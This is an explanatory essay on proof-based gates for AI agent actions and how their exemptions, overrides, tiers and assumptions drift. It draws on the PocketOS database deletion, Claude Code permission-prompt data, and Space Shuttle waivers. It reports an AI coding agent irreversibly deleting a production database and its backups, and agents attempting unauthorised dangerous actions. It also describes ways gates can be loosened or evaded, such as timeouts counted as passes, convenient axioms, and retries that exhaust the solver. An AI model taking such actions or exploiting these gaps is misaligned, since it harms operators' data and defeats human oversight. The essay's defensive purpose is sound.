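# Detecting and resisting drift in proof thresholds and exemptions for AI actions

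## How a proof requirement on AI actions works and how it loosens

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those for sending email, paying invoices, changing files or deleting databases. Nobody can yet guarantee how the model will behave. Training makes it more likely to follow instructions but does not ensure that it will, and text the agent reads in a web page or an email can redirect it. A proof requirement therefore checks the action rather than the model. Before certain actions run, the agent must supply a mathematical argument that the action respects a stated limit, and a separate program, the *verifier*, must find the argument correct. The point a proposed action has to pass through is called the *gate*.

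A proof requirement on AI actions can stay in force on paper while it covers less and less. Exemptions accumulate, actions move into categories that need no proof, and the proofs start to rely on more convenient assumptions. Anyone who runs or evaluates such a requirement needs to know how many dangerous actions still get a real check and whether that check is sound.

### Why only some actions carry a proof

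Proofs take effort to write and time to find, so most designs sort actions by their possible consequences into *tiers*, which determine what proof each action needs. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) mainly distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions. An action is reversible if the system running the agent holds a recent snapshot and can restore the earlier state without outside help. A file write that is still in a buffer is reversible, but sending an email or deleting a file from a remote store that the operator does not control is not.

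Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, surveyed agents that run networks and cloud services and grouped them by level of authority. Each level specifies which tools may read, which may write, and which gates the agent cannot bypass. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but much weaker evidence for agents that change configurations or act without human involvement. A proof requirement at the higher levels therefore applies the strictest check to the agents with the least supporting evidence.

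The alternative is to have a person approve every irreversible call, but Metere argues that people under load end up approving everything. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, warns of the same approval fatigue.

Guaranteed safe AI, a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically what an action can do to the world. The *specification* states formally what an action must or must not do. The *verifier* checks that, according to the model, the action meets the specification. "Proved safe" therefore means safe according to a particular model and specification, both of which people write and can edit.

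### The path of one deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted the database and all its volume-level backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Railway's interface let one call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let a mistake in staging, the test environment, reach production.

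If a gate had stood between the agent and Railway, the agent would have had to propose the action by naming a tool, "delete volume", and an identifier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the model can only pick from a fixed set of actions, and a trusted adapter turns an approved action into the real call. The adapter's role matters for PocketOS because a gate would protect nothing if the agent also held a token that let it call Railway directly.

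The gate looks up the action's tier. Deleting a production volume is irreversible, so its tier requires a proof. Suppose the specification requires that a restorable copy of the customer data, no more than 24 hours old, exist at all times. The agent, or a separate program that constructs proofs for it, must then prove that the deletion won't violate this requirement.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give an exact form to the task. Write D(a, s, s′) if the world model allows state s′ to occur at any point during action a, begun in state s. Write C(s) if state s satisfies the specification. Then, for every state s that satisfies the specification now and fits what the agent can see, the proof must establish this:

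for every s′, if D(a, s, s′) then C(s′); and D(a, s, s′) holds for at least one s′.

Checking every s′ covers all the outcomes the model allows, including the unlucky ones, and the states that arise partway through the action. At least one s′ is required because if the model listed no outcomes for an action, "every outcome is safe" would be trivially true, and the gate would release exactly those actions that nobody had modelled. The world also keeps changing while the agent looks for its proof (a backup may expire, for instance), so the proof must hold for the states that could arise within a waiting period specified in the request. If that period runs out, the request lapses.

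An accurate world model for PocketOS would record that the backups are on the same volume as the data. Deleting the volume then leads to a state with no copy of the data, where C fails, so no proof exists and the gate does not run the call. The agent receives the reason and can try something else, such as copying the data to other storage before it asks again. If the proof succeeds, the gate runs the call and records the request, the decision and the result, which is the audit step at the end of Metere's sequence.

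If one entry in the model wrongly recorded the backups as stored elsewhere, the proof would still be logically valid, and the gate would release the deletion that wiped out PocketOS's data. Ciliberto and colleagues name three assumptions that must hold to prevent this. The model must account for everything the tool does (coverage), the recorded state must match the world (fidelity), and the states that satisfy the specification must be safe (adequacy). The check on each call takes all three as given, so somebody has to establish them beforehand and keep them true.

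### What the gates of 2026 check

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* is a full-proof design with no tiers. Every tool call under the contract carries a proof written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. A program named the Airlock checks the proof and controls the agent's only channel to the outside. The Airlock itself derives what the agent has to prove from the contract and the tool models, so the agent cannot substitute an easier statement. Ciliberto and colleagues have published machine-checked proofs of their results but have not yet evaluated the design in practical use. They leave open whether agents can find the proofs in time and at acceptable cost.

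Other designs use formal logic to different degrees. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) translates rules for financial agents into Lean and checks a proposed action before the call goes out, though Ciliberto and colleagues note that it does not connect the accepted statement to everything that may happen while the action runs. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical conditions all true. Its gate combines the current state, the proposed action and a list of safety axioms into one formula, and passes the action if the solver finds them consistent. This is as good as a proof when the state settles every relevant fact. But if a fact is open, such as which volume holds the backups, the gate passes the action as long as it would be safe under at least one possible answer, whereas the condition in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*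 requires it to be safe under all of them.

Amazon sells a gate that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against policy rules. It has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gate blocks every call by default, and its rules, written in a language named Cedar, cover who is calling, which tool, and with what arguments. AWS uses automated reasoning to find rules that contradict one another or allow everything, but not to work out what a deletion does to the backups. Newer rules, described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, can also take account of earlier events in the session, such as whether an approval came before a transfer. A customer could use them to require a successful backup before any deletion. At PocketOS that would have helped only if the rule's author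 had also thought to check where the backup went. Ciliberto and colleagues object to policy rules in general because the author has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action does harm.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built rule-based gates that read the database before allowing a write, and tested them on a simulated airline desk. One gate checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation before the agent may cancel it. Such a gate checks current data, but it still applies a rule that somebody wrote for that one kind of call.

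For now, then, a tiered gate with full proofs at the top is a design assembled from published parts. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. Metere's scheme reserves a level for skills with machine-checked proofs, but Metere describes that level as aspirational. Most knowledge of how gates loosen comes from rule-based checks, human approval, and older fields with dangerous machinery.

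### Five ways of loosening

A gate that blocks the PocketOS deletion when first deployed may let the same deletion through a year later in any of five ways.

An *exemption*, or waiver, is a standing permission for a kind of action to run without the proof its tier requires. For example, an operator whose agents delete and rebuild staging volumes all day might exempt deletions made during staging tasks. Because this exemption depends on the task rather than the volume, an agent on a staging task that picks up a production volume's identifier could delete that volume without a proof. Exemptions can also widen by accident. AWS gives an example of an added condition that looks stricter but permits more. Exemptions are not always called exemptions, either. Under Metere's scheme, a trusted signer can examine a skill (a package of instructions and scripts for an agent) and attest to what it will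 do, after which the system automatically approves the irreversible calls on the skill's list. This waives human approval rather than a proof, but the mechanism would be the same for proofs.

An *override* is a one-off decision to run an action that the gate has refused. For example, an agent has no proof to support deleting a volume, but the disk is full and customers are waiting, so the engineer on call decides that the volume is surplus and lets the deletion run. The rule still applies to the next deletion. Exemptions and overrides are both *exceptions*, meaning that they let an action run without the proof its tier requires.

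*Reclassification* moves a kind of action to another tier, so that a different proof requirement applies. No exception appears, because the action satisfies the rules of its new tier. For example, the operator might start taking nightly snapshots, conclude that a deleted volume can be restored, and move deletion from the irreversible tier to the reversible one. If the snapshots are stored on the same volume, that conclusion is false, and Metere's definitions would still class the deletion as irreversible. But the label is an entry in the operator's list of action types, and the system does not check the storage to see whether the label is correct.

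The *proof threshold* is the strength of guarantee required before an action may run, and it may be a number. In an invented example, a tier requires the probability of permanent data loss to be at most one in a million. The verifier can prove only that the probability for a particular deletion is at most one in 30,000, so the gate blocks it. If someone loosens the requirement to one in 10,000, the same deletion passes with the same proof. At 10,000 deletions a year, that edit raises the expected losses allowed from one per century to one per year. A design such as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* has no such number to loosen, because every outcome in the model must comply.

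A *weaker proof* leaves the tier, the number and the list of exceptions unchanged. One way to weaken a proof is to add an assumption. If somebody enters "backups reside on a separate volume" as an axiom, the deletion becomes provable at once. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states that Lean certifies the derivation, but that applying the result to a running system depends on assumptions the operator has to declare separately.

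A narrower specification can also loosen a proof requirement, without any new axiom. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) constructs certificates for single irreversible actions, and the proofs in its compiled version contain no added axioms. They still rest on conditions that people wrote, such as "older than 30 days". If that condition uses the volume's creation date, a production volume in daily use for three years counts as stale, and its deletion receives a valid certificate. *VReAct* (2026) states that a deterministic gate passes anything that is wrong in a way its condition does not express.

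A gate also needs a rule for what happens when the solver runs out of time without an answer. Ciliberto and colleagues run nothing without an accepted proof, and Metere's scheme treats an unanswered request for human approval as a denial. Reddy and colleagues let a call go ahead if their airline gate crashes, so that faults in the gate do not block good calls. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a checker for shell commands that passes a command's options unchecked when it cannot extract a list of the options the tool accepts. The last two choices are defensible in a benchmark with no adversary. In a gate for deletions, they would make actions that are harder to analyse more likely to run without a proof, and an agent that keeps retrying may stumble on requests that exhaust the solver.

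Of these changes, weaker proofs are the hardest to detect in the records. If the records count a timeout as a pass or omit the assumptions behind each proof, the share of deletions with an accepted proof stays at 100 percent even as the proofs weaken.

### Why each step can look reasonable

A proof requirement can loosen without anyone acting in bad faith. The most common complaint against a gate is the *false refusal*, where it refuses a safe action, and the complaint is often correct. When Reddy and colleagues audited their four gates individually, they found that the gate on cancellations had been right all 161 times it fired, but another had a precision of 5 percent, meaning that about nineteen of every twenty refusals were wrong. An operator working with the second gate will want an exemption from it, and should probably get one.

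Althoubi gives more exact figures for this trade-off. The full checker caught 95.8 percent of invalid shell commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of valid ones. A milder setting caught 73.5 percent and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent. For a team whose agents issue a thousand valid commands a day, the milder setting cuts false alarms from 100 to 23, a change the team notices the same day. It also raises the share of invalid commands that get through from 4.2 to 26.5 percent, but the team doesn't notice this until a bad command arrives.

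Delay also creates pressure to loosen the requirement. As Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, no general procedure can prove or disprove every statement that a full-proof gate may pose. Even when a proof exists, it may be hard to find before the request times out. If a safe deletion is blocked because time ran out, it looks the same as a false refusal to the person waiting. Overriding a single timeout is sensible, but someone who gets tired of doing so may start treating all timeouts as passes.

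Writing the specification also takes a lot of work, and requirements can be missed. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Language models can draft formal statements, but on one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the meaning, so a person has to write or check them. A narrow specification takes less of that person's time and is easier to prove things about, and adding an assumption takes one line.

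Deadlines also raise the broader objection that gates stop agents from getting anything done, and the evidence on this is mixed. In one study in the review by Dantas and colleagues, a gate blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended up both safe and correct in most settings because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the reviewers give their lowest grade of certainty to most of the field's main claims, which rest on one or two studies each. Reddy and colleagues saw the opposite. Their gates raised a cheap model's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 percent by blocking calls that would have silently corrupted the bookings, and a repeat with fresh random seeds gave nearly the same gain. Almost all of that gain came from the one accurate gate. The objection may therefore be true of only some gates, and a team that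 loosens all of them under a deadline will not find out which ones were in the way.

### Drift and deliberate revision

*Drift* is a cumulative loosening of the gate that nobody decided on as a whole. If five changes each remove the proof requirement from one-fifth of the deletions that still have it, about a third of deletions will still require proof (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Each change may have had a ticket, a reason and a signature. But whoever approved the fifth compared it with the gate as it stood after the fourth, and nobody considered whether two-thirds of deletions should run without proof.

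A deliberate revision can loosen the gate just as much and be right. Suppose a provider moves all backups to separate storage, and the company tests that it can restore from them. The operator updates the world model, and many deletions that had no proof now have one. The gate passes more actions, but protection has not weakened because the model reflects a real change. An engineer might instead add "backups reside on a separate volume" because a deletion was stuck. The new line and the resulting approval figures look the same in both cases. The cases differ in the evidence for the line and in whether anybody answers for it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording, for each premise, whether the parties have a proof of it, whether a named party has taken responsibility for it, whether monitoring or testing reduces the risk, or whether they have simply accepted the risk.

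Evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Althoubi tried a variant of the shell checker that withholds judgment on one ambiguous kind of option. False alarms fell from 10.0 to 7.0 percent, and detection stayed at 95.8 percent. But Althoubi states that none of the invalid commands in the benchmark contained an error of that kind, so the test could not have shown a drop in detection. An operator who relaxed a gate because of that result would be revising it deliberately and on evidence, but the revision might still be a mistake.

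Drift also does not prove that a gate has become too loose, because a run of unplanned steps may end at a setting that a careful review would have chosen. Confirming this requires operating evidence about agents with write access, which Bilal and colleagues found thinnest.

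## What has been observed when checks on agents and machines wear down

No operator appears to have published repeated counts of the exemptions it grants from a proof requirement on agents. Existing records cover people approving an agent's commands, people reviewing an agent's code, and NASA engineers waiving safety requirements and tolerating warning signs on the Space Shuttle. None of these cases involves a machine-checked proof.

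These observations are still relevant because a proof requirement depends on people at several points. People grant the exemptions, sign the overrides, sort actions into tiers and accept the assumptions behind the proofs, and they get tired, hurry and grow used to risks. A verifier checks its ten-thousandth proof the same way it checked its first, so the findings below about approvals and waivers apply to exceptions and assumptions, and hardly at all to the verifier.

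### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts, but only 61 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting.

The 97 percent approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading, because an attentive user would approve the same share if 97 in 100 commands were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans suggests that people look harder at plans, but they may also reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, not because it is dangerous. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 percent. A rise from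 93 to 97 percent would mean that the refusal rate had more than halved, but Anthropic does not state whether both figures cover the same users and the same kinds of prompt.

An allow-rule is a line in the user's settings that lets certain commands run without a prompt, exempting them from human approval. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by hand for Bash, the program that runs typed commands. Anthropic reports that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

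Many of these rules were very broad. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete a directory or upload a file as easily as a shell command can, so Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent permission to run anything. Many of them probably meant to allow much less, as when someone approves a dozen test runs in Python and then adds a rule for Python with only tests in mind.

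Part of the growth may come from rules accumulating. A rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it, so the share of users with a rule can keep rising even while people write fewer new ones. Allow-rules also distort the 97 percent approval rate, which covers only the commands that still produce a prompt. A user who has exempted Python, for example, no longer sees prompts about it.

Some users switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about Bash. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto moved away from prompts because fatigue from frequent permission requests was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

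### A test with a planted command

Usage figures don't distinguish careful approvals from careless ones, because nobody knows which commands were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment using commands it knew were dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, in which they worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

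Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue may well explain that fall, but so might differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare people who met it early with other people who met it late. Anthropic does not state how many testers were in the late group or whether the command's timing was random. If careful testers worked more slowly and got through fewer prompts, the late group would have had a larger share of fast clickers from the start.

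The overall rate of 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how an engineer guarding a production database would behave. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The rate does show that most people will approve a plainly dangerous prompt when it comes in a run of routine ones.

Anthropic published these results as part of its case for replacing the prompts with its own check. In auto mode, a separate model examines the user's request and the agent's next action, and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This model blocked 937 of the testers' 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026.

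The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It let 116 through, and the testers blocked only 6 of those, so adding human review after the classifier would still have let 110 through. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at their usual rate of 13.6 percent, they would have stopped about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands that fool the classifier also tend to fool people.

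The comparison with inattentive testers does not show all of the classifier's weaknesses. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted a dangerous action that the user had not authorised. The classifier missed 17 percent, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

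The same post contains a clear example of trading protection for convenience. Auto mode first applies a fast filter, then has the model reason about whatever the filter flags. The second step cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but it raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. Anthropic made this trade deliberately and published both numbers, which distinguishes it from drift. Althoubi's shell checker showed the same kind of tradeoff.

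Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, because commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The hardest cases then depend on user approval, which did worse than the classifier in Anthropic's experiment. Users may read a single question after a series of blocks more closely than they would the fiftieth routine prompt, but the experiment did not test that.

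### Reviewers of agents' code

Claude Code's figures mostly describe single points in time. Seeing a check wear down requires following the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with people who review code written by agents. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software, an agent submits a proposed change as a *pull request*, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or comment. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 reviewers, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such requests. The researchers split each reviewer's record at its midpoint in time and compared the two halves.

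Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of reviews in the early half to 36.8 percent in the late half. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest did not change. Across all reviews, sorted by the reviewer's experience at the time, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the least experienced tenth to 42.4 percent in the most experienced tenth, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent.

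Reviewers also left fewer comments on particular lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people were inspecting the code less closely. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would find less wrong with it.

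The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The data do not separate reading from waiting in a queue, so the increase does not show whether reviewers read more carefully. The researchers think a growing backlog explains most of it.

To test whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of agents' requests and 37.8 percent of people's. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents was about 10 percentage points higher. In July, the rates were 41.7 percent for agents and 22.2 percent for people, though the figure for people rests on only 207 reviews. General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the comparison covers reviewers only as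 a group, because too few individuals had reviewed enough requests of both kinds to compare how each person treated them.

The remaining possibility is that the agents got better, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of their code. Yu and colleagues state that they had no direct measure of code quality and that all four agents they compared received updates during 2025. As evidence against improvement, they report that pull requests hardly changed in size and that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas an improvement in the agents should appear as an effect of date. But size is a poor measure of quality, and reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

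Someone running a gate faces the same difficulty when overrides become more common. The engineers who sign them may have learned which refusals are mistaken, or they may have stopped examining the actions. The only way to tell is to check the actions they let through, and the approval rate doesn't include that check. The reviewer data also can't show whether a rising override rate predicts harm.

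### Waivers on the Space Shuttle

For more than twenty years, NASA required a backup for any shuttle part whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, but managers could sign a waiver to fly a part without one. Investigators counted these waivers after two fatal accidents.

After the loss of Challenger in January 1986, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA to Study 2,000 Safety-Critical Parts* (1986) that the shuttle had 748 Criticality 1 parts, which had no backup. Of these, 617 had waivers. The other 131 were mainly large structures such as wings, which did not need waivers because they cannot be duplicated.

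The 617 waivers on 748 parts are weak evidence that the requirement had collapsed, because the category consists of parts without a backup, and every such part was bound to have either a waiver or an exemption from needing one. Marion Merrell, a NASA safety director, said that a shuttle cannot fly without some of these parts, such as pressure vessels. The number of waivers therefore matters less than whether the engineering judgment behind each one was sound and still up to date.

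The list of critical items had grown by the time Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 items in Criticality 1 and 1R together, of which 3,233 had waivers. The 3,233 cannot be compared with the 617 from Challenger, because Criticality 1R covers parts that have a backup and the Challenger figure included only parts without one.

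Press accounts make the comparison harder. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that Columbia flew with twice as many waivers on critical systems as Challenger. It also gives a figure of 1,672 without making clear which shuttle it refers to. The figure is probably Challenger's, because the board counted 3,233 for Columbia, which is 1.93 times as many.

On that assumption, the number of waivers nearly doubled, but the share of critical items with a waiver rose only from about 71 percent for Challenger to about 77 percent for Columbia. The Challenger share would be based on 1,672 waivers for 2,369 critical items (748 in Criticality 1 and 1,621 in Criticality 1R). Most of the increase in waivers came from a longer list of critical items, which may mean that the shuttle had become more dangerous, or that NASA had looked harder for dangers after Challenger.

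The board was more troubled by how NASA maintained its waivers. More than 36 percent of the 3,233 had not been reviewed in ten years. According to Kelly, most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from a clear-out after the Challenger accident. NASA had therefore reset the list once and then left much of it alone, rather than adding exemptions steadily over the seventeen years. Meanwhile, the shuttles aged and the evidence about them changed.

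The original waiver decisions were also criticized. The board quotes a 1988 review, commissioned after Challenger, which found few consistent criteria for granting or refusing a waiver and reasons that seemed biased towards showing that a design was safe. An independent team repeated part of this criticism in 1999, when it found deficiencies in the system for tracking waivers. In 2003, the waiver section of NASA's problem database was still so hard to use that only the most expert users could find their way around it.

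The total number of waivers was even higher. Malik (2005), in *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight*, reported about 6,000 before Columbia's last launch, most with no plan to remove them. NASA then reviewed them all. Shortly before the next flight in 2005, Kelly reported that about 500 were left, while *Backstop*, a report from the same period, gave a figure of about 300.

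Much of that reduction came from removing waivers for parts that no longer flew, waivers for equipment that NASA had since redesigned, and duplicates for the same problem. One old rule required a separate waiver for every piece of equipment that gave off electromagnetic interference, and the shuttle programme's deputy manager, Wayne Hale, remarked that even a wristwatch does that. The figure of 6,000 therefore overstated the danger. But Hale explained that the excess waivers also did harm, because managers could not pick out the ones that mattered. A member of the accident board told TIME, in *Did NASA Waive Safety?*, that many waivers were legitimate but others were "things you've learned to live with".

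### How a known fault became an acceptable one

The O-rings whose failure destroyed Challenger had a waiver. These rubber seals keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of a booster rocket. NASA first classified them as Criticality 1R because each joint had a second ring as a backup. In December 1982 it moved them to Criticality 1, after engineers found that the first ring might slip out of place just after ignition, in which case the backup could not be relied on.

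The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the shuttle programme's manager approved this change after a telephone call, without convening the board responsible for requirements. The approval also allowed a request to waive the backup requirement. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a senior official signed the waiver less than a month after the move to Criticality 1, which exempted the seals from the main requirement of their new, stricter category. A count of parts in the top category would have shown a tightening, even though the boosters kept flying with the same joint.

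The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying shuttles with seals it knew were faulty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA's records showed her that people had consistently followed the agency's decision procedure, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure to launch. Engineers examined the damage after each flight and made a repair, and the next shuttle came back. NASA gradually came to treat the seal problem as an acceptable risk. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

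In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as redefining something abnormal as normal, step by step. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so a search for violations can miss it.

A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a flaw destroys a vehicle once in fifty flights on average, the chance of twenty safe flights in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so a clean record of that length is likely even with a serious flaw. Similarly, if an exemption lets an agent delete storage volumes without a proof, twenty harmless deletions do not show that the next one will be harmless, especially if all twenty were in the test environment.

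Columbia was lost to a different fault with a similar history. At launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot air during re-entry. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job. After foam came off the same part of the tank on an earlier flight, STS-112, managers approved the next launch by repeating old assessments. During Columbia's mission, the manager in charge looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email. NASA's main problem database listed a foam strike only if someone had formally declared it an anomaly, so it undercounted the strikes.

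The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing had to show that there was a safety problem before managers would ask for them, which they could hardly do without the photographs. The board thought the programme should have had to prove that the shuttle was safe. The same reversal would occur at an agent's gate if a deletion could go ahead unless somebody proved it harmful.

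The engineers did analyze the damage, and their analysis shows how a proof can weaken. They applied a model named Crater to a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their slides mentioned this mismatch at the bottom, under a heading that described the results as conservative. In the terms Ciliberto and colleagues use for agents, this was a failure of coverage, because the model did not account for a foam strike of that size.

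Vaughan described both accidents as the end of a gradual slide. The board reached much the same view, but this does not independently confirm her theory because, according to NASA's history, she wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents. Both cases also come from investigations that worked backwards from a disaster, so they cannot show how many other faults NASA came to accept that never hurt anyone.

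### Taking waivers away from the programme that wanted them

Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule and costs, and also set and waived the technical requirements. The board that investigated the accident recommended moving the requirements, and the sole power to waive them, to an independent engineering authority. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Flight International that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. It would also look for trends and decide what counted as an anomaly.

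The board compared NASA with three programmes that had largely avoided accidents: SUBSAFE, which the US Navy set up to keep submarines from flooding, the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and the Aerospace Corporation's independent checks on Air Force launches. It concluded that in such organisations, engineers independent of the programme managers set the technical requirements and decide on waivers. SUBSAFE, for example, grants few waivers, and a programme manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs agreement from both the body responsible for the requirement and the body that checks compliance. The board chose all three programmes because of their good records, so the comparison cannot show how much of their success comes from keeping these decisions independent of programme managers. Other evidence also supports bringing in auditors from outside the organisation.

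NASA followed the advice before the shuttle flew again, giving a new authority under its chief engineer the power to approve waivers. Engineers kept requesting them, and Malik reported that they brought Hale 25 waivers for minor issues as Discovery moved towards its launch pad in 2005. One was for a mark that an engineer had wiped off a seal with a cloth before asking permission. A simple count of waivers gives that mark the same weight as the fault in Challenger's O-rings.

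## Counting exemptions, overrides and reclassifications

NASA's waiver totals were hard to interpret because they mixed serious faults with trivial entries. A gate's operator can avoid much of this trouble by recording every exception in the same form on the day someone grants it, and by recording every tier change.

### What to record

Azure Policy, a feature of Microsoft's cloud service, checks whether a customer's storage accounts and other resources follow rules the customer has chosen. Its exemptions resemble exemptions from a proof requirement, although it does not check agents' actions. Microsoft's sample exemption record lists the resource, the two rules set aside, the team that requested the exemption, the approver, the approval date, a ticket number and an end date. Each exemption is classed as either *mitigated*, which means that the customer meets the purpose of the rule in another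 way, or *waiver*, which usually means that the customer accepts the breach for a time. But the end date and the names of the requester and approver are optional, so an exemption can run indefinitely with no named approver.

At a gate, all of these fields should be compulsory. In an invented example, an operator exempts the deletion of staging volumes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete a storage volume |
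| Rule set aside | Proof that a restorable copy of customer data, at most 24 hours old, exists |
| Reason | A script rebuilds these volumes every night, and they hold no customer data |
| Requester | Platform team, named engineer |
| Approver | Named safety engineer outside the platform team |
| Scope | Volumes whose names begin with "staging-" (312 on the day of approval) |
| Start date | 1 March |
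| End date | 31 May |

The scope has both a pattern and a number because the pattern may match more volumes later, and the approver agreed to 312.

An override needs the same fields, but its scope is a single request, and the record should identify the refusal it reverses. Recording how long the approver took is also useful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention.

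Oil refineries keep similar records when they bypass a safety trip, an automatic device that puts equipment into a safe state. In *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, Deshpande, an engineer at TOTAL, describes the form used at the company's Port Arthur refinery. Staff record the reason for the bypass, the equipment affected, and the names of the equipment's owner and the person who installs the bypass. They also record what other measures will control the risk while the trip is off, and an exemption from a proof should include the same information. Renewals go on the same form, so the date of the first bypass stays visible. Deshpande gives no figures on whether the form prevented accidents.

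For a tier change, the record should include the kind of action, the old and new tiers, the evidence for the move, the requester, the approver, the date, and how many such actions ran in the previous month. It should also link to any exemption for the same kind of action, since an exemption can cancel a move to a stricter tier, as a waiver did for Challenger's O-rings.

The gate also has to log every action that runs, including those in lower tiers, and an ordinary log may not hold enough detail. NIST, the US standards agency, says an audit record must establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. It lists the access rules invoked only as additional information that organisations may consider. A log could therefore meet the basic requirement and show that an agent deleted a volume at 14:03, but not which exemption allowed it.

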